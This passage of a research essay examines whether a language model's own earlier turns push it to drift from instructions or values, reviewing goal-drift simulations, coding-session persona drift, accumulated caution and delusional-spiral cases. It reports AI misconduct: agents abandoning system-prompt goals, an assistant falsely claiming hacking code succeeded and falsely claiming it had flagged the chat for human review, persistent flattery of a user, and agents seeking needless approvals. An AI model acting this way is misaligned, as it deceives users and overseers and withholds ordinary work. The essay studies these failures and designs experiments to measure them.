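Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent's tendency to repeat its earlier actions helps it in one version and harms it in the other. An agent that has bought the right stocks for many quarters can withstand pressure by continuing to do so, while an agent coming out of a profit phase has to change what it has been doing. If the instruction simply lost influence with distance, that would not explain the contrast, since it was further back at the end of a 30-quarter run under pressure than after 16 quarters of profit-seeking and ten of testing. But the agents with a profit phase also had a harder task, because they had to check the fund's size, notice the change and reorganise the portfolio. A weak model could fail at that even if its earlier actions had no influence on it.

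At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what its goal was. After a profit phase followed by outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of its runs, even though the correct goal was still in its system prompt. GPT-4o mini may have inferred its goal from its purchases, much as Bem's theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour.

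### Distance or imitation

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by running ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a set-up to see what it contributed. One ablation tested whether distance from the instructions was responsible. The researchers replaced the profit phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original text. This kept the goal just as far from the agent's final decisions but removed the record of profit-seeking from the context. Except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than after a real profit phase and rose only slightly with length.

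This is evidence against distance as the main cause, though the filler was a single repeated token, which is unusually easy to ignore. Li and colleagues attribute attention decay to varied user text crowding out the system prompt, and this filler didn't vary.

The other ablation tested imitation. The researchers kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would call no tools. It would neither buy the right stocks nor sell the wrong ones, so it would get the highest possible drift score. Scores rose with the number of meaningless replies, as harmful answers do in a many-shot prompt, and they tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment.

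Arike and colleagues conclude that pattern imitation explains goal drift better than distance does. They call their result with meaningless replies "only suggestive evidence", because most of its correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. The failures also differ, because an agent that copies random strings has broken down, while one that keeps its profit stocks is still managing a portfolio, but for the wrong goal.

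The ablation has another weakness as a test of self-consistency pressure. The random strings always appeared in the agent's own turns, so we can't tell whether they would have had the same effect in someone else's. They also contained no position, character or story for the agent to be consistent with.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini continued records of profit phases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and Claude continued GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it had on its own records at every length, and Claude scored above zero for drift through action for the first time. Every record ended with at least 95% of the portfolio in profit stocks, so the purchases alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers think Claude's written reasoning contained reminders of the final goal. However, most of the individual differences were not significant, and Claude still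 drifted far less than GPT-4o mini when both continued the same kind of record.

### Taking over a weaker agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with the newer models GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When explicitly prompted to maximise profit, all five kept to that goal through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini drifted again.

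The researchers then took one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. They used a different score, which describes the portfolio at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W) / T,

where R is the money in the right stocks, W is the money in the wrong ones and T is the total budget. A portfolio of only right stocks scores 0 and one of only wrong stocks scores 1. An agent that inherits a bad portfolio can therefore still get back to zero.

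Every model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. The results varied a lot from run to run, and starting from a different GPT-4o-mini run might have changed them.

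The newer models also took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had finished a temporary emissions phase and failed to return properly to pursuing profit. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini with reasoning consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters after a 16-quarter phase, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-quarter phase. The other models put new money into profit stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

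GPT-4o-mini had written the record, but it appeared in the newer model's own turns, so the experiment resembles a very long series of planted turns. The results suggest that a model can continue earlier actions it didn't produce. They don't suggest that the newer models would start to drift on their own. Under the same pressure, those models wrote records with no drift, which should have helped them avoid drifting later. The danger is greatest when one model hands a job to another, for example when a company has a cheap model start a task and a better one finish it.

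The new agent inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks along with the record, so its drift score was high before it had done anything. The record probably also included messages praising the drift, since the simulation sends them once an agent gives way. The instructions may not have made clear whether the agent should sell what it already held. GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to the profit goal with a less explicit prompt, but it consistently succeeded when the prompt said that the budget included current holdings. Giving a model the same portfolio in a fresh conversation would show how much of the remaining drift comes from the record.

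### Own records and reversed goals

Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own record would influence it more than one it hadn't written, because earlier research suggests that advanced models can recognise and favour their own writing. They had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally switched when it reasoned first, but without reasoning it consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

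These two may simply have missed an unannounced edit far back in the context. Anthropic no longer lets developers make such edits freely on its newest model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that a request can fail with an error if it returns the model's earlier reasoning after the system prompt has changed, and that developers should put new instructions in the latest turn.

In a third test, which had no record, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message straight after it set low emissions as the goal. The table shows which goal three of the models followed in each test.

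| Test | Goal in the system prompt | Goal pursued in the record | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover from GPT-4o-mini | Profit | Drift towards low emissions | Low emissions | Low emissions | Profit |
| Rewritten system prompt | Low emissions | Profit | Profit | Low emissions | Low emissions |
| Contradictory user message | Profit | None | Mostly profit | Low emissions | Profit |

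Qwen followed the record whichever goal it favoured, but mostly obeyed the system prompt when there was no record. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a record can override an instruction. Gemini always chose low emissions with either kind of record, so its apparent drift may partly reflect a trained preference for protecting the environment. That preference can't have been very strong, because Gemini did pursue profit under pressure when it had written the whole record itself. GPT-5.1 always followed the system prompt.

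Gemini continued GPT-4o-mini's drift but immediately abandoned its own earlier strategy, which doesn't support the idea that a model's own record influences it more than another model's does. However, the two tests had opposite goals. A fair comparison would give a model two records of the same drift, one its own and one from another model.

### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues also had the models order the queue in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the administration sent messages urging the agent to rank patients by severity.

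Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers think the inherited record mattered less here because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention differences in simulation length and the models' own preferences as possible reasons.

In this simulation, a model that "drifts" treats the sickest patients first, which is probably closer to the values developers try to instil. A high drift score shows that an agent has abandoned its instructions, but not whether a bad habit or a good value was responsible. Post-training also teaches models to obey the developer, so these experiments are relevant to trained values, but mainly to obedience. They don't test whether a long record would lead an agent to lie or to help with a crime.

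### Questions in the middle of a coding session

Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions of real work from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. At chosen points in a session, they copied the conversation so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session.

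The main test gave 23 models the 9,643-step session as context and questioned them at 12 points in it. The control was meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. On a question about a favourite programming language, a reply that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that simply chose Python scored 0. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

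On five questions about coding and the model itself, the gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 in Cohere's small Command R7B to 0.83 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Claude Opus 4.1 was an exception, with a gap of −0.05, which the researchers consider an important open question. Part of the explanation may be that Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it talked freely about its preferences even without a coding session.

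During the session, these models lost the assistant persona only in their tone and how they described themselves. The study provides no evidence that their values changed. Its 25 questions cover subjects such as favourite books, tiredness and friendship with the user, and none tests whether the model would give harmful help or say something false under pressure. On questions such as "Are you a person?", the average gap among six models with clear drift was only 0.09.

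Some of the change may even have made the replies more accurate, since a model whose context is full of debugging can reasonably answer yes when asked "Have you ever debugged a really frustrating problem?" In one check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap over the five main questions was 1.18, and about half of it came from that question. Replies to it scored 3 after the filler and 0 after the real session.

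The measured effect also depends on the judge. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed on whether the gap was positive or negative. Among newer models, the gap was 1.20 in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6.

### An early change

If the pressure grows with the record, the gap should widen steadily. Ding and colleagues closely measured the start of the main session in four Claude models.

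| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

In the three models that changed, most of the change happened by step 25. The gaps grew slightly up to step 1,000, but by no more than the measurement uncertainty, and they averaged 0.63 to 0.83 over the whole session. For Claude Sonnet 5, across all 57 sessions, the gap was present by the first tenth of the session and then shrank slightly. Compaction did not reset the gap, and the average change across 169 compactions was −0.03.

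The content of the session hardly mattered either. Shuffled passages from the real session had about the same effect as the session itself, and so did passages from somebody else's session. Shuffled text has no story to continue, and another person's project doesn't commit the model to anything in this one. So the models were probably responding to the tone of people and agents at work, either by imitating the pattern or by reacting to the setting. A Claude model had written the record, so for most of the 23 models it came from another company's model. The researchers say that drift caused by a model's own record remains untested for the whole group.

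Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant end of their axis, which seems to contradict these results, but the two teams probably measured different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards that end, its internal state moved as expected, but its replies did not sound any more like a standard assistant's.

The sessions made some models worse at following instructions. The researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Compared with the filler, a real session reduced compliance by 17.5 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.1, 20.3 in Sonnet 4.6, 37.9 in Sonnet 4.5 and 52.9 in Haiku 4.5. Replies from the first three were typically 5 to 10 times as long as after the filler. Opus 4.1 had shown no change in persona, so the effects on persona and instruction-following are at least partly separate. Sonnet 4.6's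 replies stayed the same length when the instruction specified the exact output, such as a fixed line of code. Several newer models followed strict formats almost perfectly after a real session.

A short exchange could reverse the change of tone. It contained a reminder that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences, a scripted acknowledgement, and an example of a one-line reply. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect was still strong about 100 messages later. Exchanges of the same form with unrelated content raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. The reminder was almost an instruction on how to answer the test questions, so its success is unsurprising. Still, about 78 tokens outweighed a long record, much as one late refusal outweighed 32 harmful examples in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

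### Caution that builds up

An agent's record could also make it too careful. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, includes "caution that builds up" among the behaviours developers may need to correct. Agents showing this behaviour ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists this among the differences between Fable 5.2 and earlier models.

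Self-consistency pressure could produce these symptoms. The agent repairing the booking page might ask the baker before deleting a temporary file, then ask again before renaming another. Each request would add an example of checking first to the agent's own turns, and by the afternoon it might ask before running a harmless test. Developers train agents to check before risky actions, so its earlier turns would be strengthening a trained value until it became a nuisance. The general claim covers only cases where earlier turns override trained values, but the same pressure should also be able to exaggerate those values.

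The symptoms alone don't establish this cause. Agents on long projects often carry notes and rules from one session to the next, and caution can also build up in them. A line such as "always ask before touching the database", added after one mishap, would act as an instruction in every later session. In its guide, Anthropic suggests removing lines from such notes and rules, among other changes. The baker's replies could matter too, since someone who patiently approves every request gives the agent reason to think the requests are welcome.

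A developer could separate these causes by starting a new session with the same notes and rules but without the old conversation. If the agent immediately asked for needless approvals, the cause would be the notes or the model's training. If it worked normally, the developer could restore the old conversation without the agent's requests to see whether those requests or the baker's replies had made it so cautious.

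## Two public cases of long conversations going wrong

Apart from the coding sessions, few of the conversations in these experiments lasted more than about 100 turns, and most of the users were simulated. Two well-documented cases involved real people using ordinary chat products.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. The press soon reported strange conversations with it. According to *Bing Unbound*, a reporter from The Verge asked the chatbot for gossip about Microsoft, and it claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams without their knowledge. When a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, it declared its love for him and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other.

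Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company thought long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said the model sometimes reflected the user's tone, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, as TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* reported.

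Neither of Microsoft's explanations involves the chatbot's own earlier replies. Limiting the number of turns, like deleting the history, reduces both those replies and the user's messages, so it can't separate their effects. Newspapers also pick the strangest conversations, so these cases don't show how often long sessions went wrong.

### A mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days. He later gave the transcript to The New York Times because he wanted AI companies to prevent such conversations. The newspaper's account is available from DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, over nine tenths of the text.

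The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks asked for a simple explanation of pi after his son showed him a video about it. They moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the turning point, after which the replies became flattering. ChatGPT later called his vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary. Pressure to stay consistent with its earlier replies can't easily explain the first compliment, because those replies had been fairly straightforward.

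Over the following days, ChatGPT told Brooks that his theory had applications in logistics, cryptography and quantum physics. When he asked for proof, it wrote programs meant to break standard encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success. A real success would have threatened the security of payments and private messages, so Brooks responsibly tried to warn people. ChatGPT drafted messages to security professionals and government agencies. Almost nobody answered, and ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious his findings were.

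Each new claim supported or extended an earlier one, much as GPT-4 had invented factors that supported its wrong answer about a prime number. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. By that point the scene was about a world-changing discovery, and advice to get some sleep would have disrupted it. The chatbot was staying consistent with a story more than with a position it had stated.

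### The reality checks

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he didn't. Near the end, puzzled that no expert had replied, he asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound."

The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers after a single "Are you sure?", whereas ChatGPT defended a false claim against dozens of challenges. This looks like self-consistency pressure, but a sycophantic model would also have reassured Brooks, because people who ask whether they sound delusional usually hope to hear no. ChatGPT had already reassured him fully on the first night, so the reassurance can't show whether the pressure grew.

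Brooks finally described the project to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it put the chance that the claims were true close to 0%. He told ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the discovery wasn't real. It could still reverse its position after writing a million words in the conversation. It may have done so because of Gemini's assessment, or it may have deferred to Brooks once he no longer believed the story.

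### The promise to report itself

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript and describes what followed in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, and it replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for the report's status, and it described several critical flags and a pending human review.

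OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic flags existed. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, ChatGPT's claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left.

The model had just abandoned its story about the mathematics, so pressure to stay consistent with that story doesn't explain the first promise. Brooks had asked for a report, and the promise gave him what he wanted. The later details about flags do fit self-consistency pressure, because they supported a promise already in the transcript. They also fit sycophancy, since Brooks plainly hoped the report had gone through.

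### The nearest thing to a control

To test whether Gemini's verdict meant it was a better judge than ChatGPT, the New York Times reporters gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each reply to Brooks's next message. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they entered the conversation. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both models encouraged him to eat but also confirmed his breakthroughs.

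So Gemini rejected the claims in a fresh conversation but went along with them in the middle of this one. The context evidently mattered a great deal, and its length mattered less, since each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages. The story may have taken three weeks of conversation to become so elaborate, but a model could go along with it after reading only a short excerpt.

ChatGPT wrote the replies in the excerpts, which makes them a kind of planted turn. The excerpts also contained Brooks's own messages, so we can't tell whether those or ChatGPT's replies swayed the models. The models also faced different questions in the two settings. Brooks summarised the whole project for Gemini and asked for its opinion, while his message about not eating didn't ask whether the theory was true. The version of Gemini he used may also have differed from the one the reporters tested.

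### Memory, training and agreement

ChatGPT can't have reread the whole record each time it replied. GPT-4o, its default model at the time, could read at most 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly a tenth of the million words. Older material could reach the model only if someone repeated it or the product's memory feature retrieved it. OpenAI had extended that memory across separate chats in February 2025, so, as Toner points out, a new chat didn't really start fresh.

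Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, which complicates the idea of a single growing record. One user kept a chatbot's character going by pasting the same description of it into new conversations. In such cases the user or the software carries the story into a new conversation, and the model continues it from a short text.

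The model's training is another possible cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to endorse harmful and delusional statements, and withdrew it four days later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Brooks asked about pi a week after the withdrawal, but the version he used still had the problem. Futurism reported that Adler ran the transcript through classifiers OpenAI had helped develop, and that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Once Brooks had accepted the theory, though, ChatGPT would usually have given the same answer whether it was agreeing with him or with its own earlier replies.

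Sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who initially considers a true and a false hypothesis equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule over 100 rounds. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often the user became at least 99% confident in the false hypothesis. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require self-consistency pressure, though such pressure may still have contributed to the one in Brooks's conversation.

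### Whose words kept the delusion going?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two influences statistically, using 390,447 messages from 19 users who had experienced delusions. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message raised the log-odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion later. After n further replies by the chatbot, the effect is

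β e^(−λn),

where β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of decay. For the user's messages, β was 5.68 and λ was 1.51. For the chatbot's own messages, β was 1.25 and λ was 0.27. The user's influence therefore started out stronger but faded much faster. After two replies, a delusional message from the user added 0.28 to the log-odds, and one from the chatbot added 0.73.

These effects add up over successive messages. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds, compared with 0.24 for the user's. Mehta and colleagues call the chatbot's influence on itself "self-consistency maintenance" and conclude that it did more than sycophancy to sustain the delusions. This is the most direct evidence from real conversations that a model's earlier words influence what it says later.

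This is still only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, so the chatbots' total was larger partly because it included more such messages. A user who stays on the subject without restating the delusion counts as neutral, and the model may then attribute the effect of the user's continued interest to the chatbot. The labelling model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were.

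Even taken at face value, the estimates imply a pressure that nearly levels off within ten replies rather than growing for weeks. If every reply endorses a delusion, the total effect after N replies is 1 − e^(−0.27N) of its maximum, or 93% after ten replies. If λ were much smaller than 0.27, the pressure would have kept building for longer.

### What OpenAI changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures and did not identify the cause.

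OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month, partly to reduce sycophancy, and had begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. In October it updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The share of desirable replies in conversations that suggested psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%.

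OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. Memory can therefore now make a model more careful, whereas in Brooks's case it may have helped preserve the story. In long single conversations, the May updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. According to Santa Clara University, Adler has also warned that companies tend to publish figures that reflect well on them.

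### Later tests by outside researchers

Researchers in New York and London tested five models with a fictional user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They compared the models' replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the least safe, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. A longer history also contains more signs that the user is unwell, and those signs apparently influenced these two models more than the user's story did.

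*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It gave newer models up to 20 messages from a transcript and had them answer the user's latest message. Each model always continued from the original chatbot's replies, because its own were never added to the history. GPT-5.4 endorsed the user's delusion in 1.2% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3%, GPT-4o in 36.7% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

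The original replies, most of them by GPT-4o, had endorsed the delusion 85.4% of the time. Some of the gap between these and GPT-4o's new replies exists because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. The rest may come from the memory, system prompts and model versions that the replay left out. These factors are also unknown for Brooks's transcript.

GPT-5.4 did worse when it read more of the original conversation. With 350 additional messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Every 100 additional messages also raised its rate of delusion-related behaviour, such as claiming to be sentient, by about four percentage points. This increase remained after the researchers controlled for the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour, so they conclude that the accumulated replies don't fully explain the effect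 of length.

However, the share of replies that endorse a delusion is the wrong measure for a pressure that depends on their number. If one reply in ten endorses a delusion, there are five examples after 50 replies and 20 after 200. Growing self-consistency pressure could therefore still explain the increase, but so could the user's messages, which accumulated at the same time.

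## How to measure the effect

As a conversation grows, the model's own words accumulate, but the opening instructions also move further from the latest message, the user makes more requests, and the subject may become riskier. In Salmani and Lewis's conversation trees, for example, each extra round added both a reply from the assistant and another push from the simulated user. A count of failures can also rise when the model's behaviour stays the same. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in 50 replies is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

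Self-consistency pressure could make bad behaviour more common as an interaction gets longer, but so could any of these other causes. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the final request fixed and change one feature of the history at a time.

### Four matched conversations

In the baker's case, the versions of the test would differ only in their earlier messages. Each would end with the same message, in which the user gives the figures and asks for a paragraph assuring the bank that the forecast is realistic.

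The fresh version has no earlier messages. The filler version has twenty messages on a neutral subject, such as converting recipes from ounces to grams, with as many tokens as the real conversation. In the accountant version, the baker passes on emails in which an accountant says several times that the forecast might come true. In the own-words version, the same statements appear in the model's replies. The table gives invented violation rates, meaning the percentage of conversations in which the model writes the misleading paragraph.

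| Version | Violation rate (invented) | Increase over the row above | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2% | – | – |
| Filler | 4% | 2 points | Length |
| Accountant | 9% | 5 points | Content |
| Own words | 12% | 3 points | Authorship |

In this example, the result rises by 10 points from the fresh version to the own-words version. Of those points, 2 come from length, 5 come from reading hopeful statements, whoever made them, and 3 come from the model having made the statements itself. An experimenter who ran only these two versions might credit all 10 points to self-consistency.

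The split also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the three increases are 0.71, 0.86 and 0.32, so length matters about twice as much as authorship, although it matters less than authorship in percentage points. Percentage points show how many more misleading paragraphs the model would write. Log-odds suit the theory of Bigelow and colleagues, in which the effects of trained dispositions and evidence in the context add on that scale. Experimenters should choose a scale before they see the results.

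Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes a large experiment. With 200 conversations in each version, the standard error of the gap between 9% and 12% is about 3 points, as large as the gap itself. An experimenter would need about 1,600 conversations in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

The accountant version is the hardest to build. A user who quotes a hopeful email may seem to agree with it, which would make sycophancy a possible cause again, so the baker should pass the emails on without comment. The quotations should also appear where the model's own statements would, since Chen and colleagues found that the effect of a single refusal depended heavily on its position. Kumaran and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving the words in place and telling Gemma that another model had written them, but this method works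 only if the model believes that claim.

Changing the speaker may also fail to separate the assistant from other speakers. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a post-trained model's preference for harmless tasks also shapes its predictions of what the user will say. If models don't fully distinguish the two speakers, words in the user's turn might influence them partly as their own words do, and the measured effect of authorship would be too small.

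### Histories that researchers have edited

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, came close to comparing the filler and own-words versions. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, as in Laban's tests, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. Results varied a lot between tasks. Scores for calling software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for writing code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the model could no longer see its earlier code.

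In 264 of the conversations, they also repeated the placeholder until it had as many words as the original reply. The long placeholders raised scores by 0.068 and the short ones by 0.069, so the length of the earlier replies hardly mattered in these tasks. However, the long placeholders matched the replies in words, not tokens, and consisted of one repeated word, a weakness shared by the filler Arike and colleagues used.

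The study also shows why each version should be compared with an unedited rerun. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and 64% of these improved after at least one replacement. But a model that failed once may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by an average of 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation without the edit. Results varied even when the model's word choice was not randomized. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, only 43 had the same effect every time, whether that was helping, hurting or making no difference.

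*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes a similar test that replaces the original replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length. Neither test assigns the original words to another speaker, so neither can separate the effect of what the words say from the effect of the model having written them. Both also measure how well a model does a task, not whether it keeps to its trained values.

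*DailySafe* (2026) made the opposite edit, changing one of the user's earlier messages and leaving the model's replies alone. In one of its 60 cases, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. Four recent models supported going ahead in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was real and in 71% to 85% when it was not. Their earlier replies therefore did not stop them from using a changed fact. In half of the cases, though, those replies were neutral acknowledgements, which gave the models little to be consistent with.

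*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in LLMs* (Harshavardhan, 2026) includes another control that would be useful here. Models built on their own earlier answers in one condition and answered repeatedly without seeing those answers in another, which separates the effect of rereading from the effect of repetition. The models' stated confidence changed most on open-ended questions and hardly at all on factual ones, and it sometimes fell.

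### Testing the full claim

Measuring the authorship effect at a single length would show only whether the pressure exists. The general claim is also that the pressure grows as the record gets longer, comes from pretraining, and overrides trained values. Each of these needs its own comparison.

To test for growth, let n be the number of concessions in the history. The authorship effect in log-odds is

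A(n) = log-odds(violation | n own concessions) − log-odds(violation | n concessions by the accountant).

If the claim is true, A(n) should rise with n. Longer conversations usually contain more concessions, so the experimenter should vary length and the number of concessions separately. One series could keep every conversation at 100 messages and include 1, 10 or 40 concessions, with filler for the rest. Another could spread 10 concessions through each conversation and vary the conversation's length.

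If the pressure comes from pretraining, it should also appear in base models. Violation rates would measure it poorly there, because Nguyen found that base models have little or no preference for harmless tasks. A base model might write the misleading paragraph most of the time even in the fresh version, which would leave the rate little room to rise. A shift in log-odds, such as Armstrong's coupling, would be easier to compare between base and post-trained models.

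Experimenters should also vary what the model commits to. The baker's model could concede that sales might double, insist that they would not, or recommend a brand of oven. If self-consistency pressure is the cause, violations should increase after the concession, decrease after the insistence, and stay the same after the oven recommendation. If the oven recommendation raised the violation rate as much as the concession did, the cause would be something about long conversations in general.

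The full experiment is large but feasible. With three record sizes and three kinds of commitment, each model needs 22 versions: one fresh, three filler, nine accountant and nine own-words. Testing a base model and its post-trained counterpart therefore takes 44. At 1,600 conversations per version, the total is about 70,000, roughly a third of the number Laban's team simulated.

### When a model recognises planted text

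In the own-words version, the experimenter writes the statements attributed to the model. A model that notices this may give them less weight, which would make the measured authorship effect too small. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models notice planted text and how often they resist it.

The researchers had GPT-5 write everyday either-or questions, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, and the researchers used only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences and DeepSeek V3 had 346. The researchers avoided politics and ethics because a model might reject a harmful statement for being harmful without realising that someone had planted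 it.

The researchers then planted text that favoured the other option. In some trials they wrote the start of the model's reasoning, and in others they wrote about the first 25 words of its reply. In a third set they planted a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for one final answer. This third set is closest to the own-words version of the baker's conversation.

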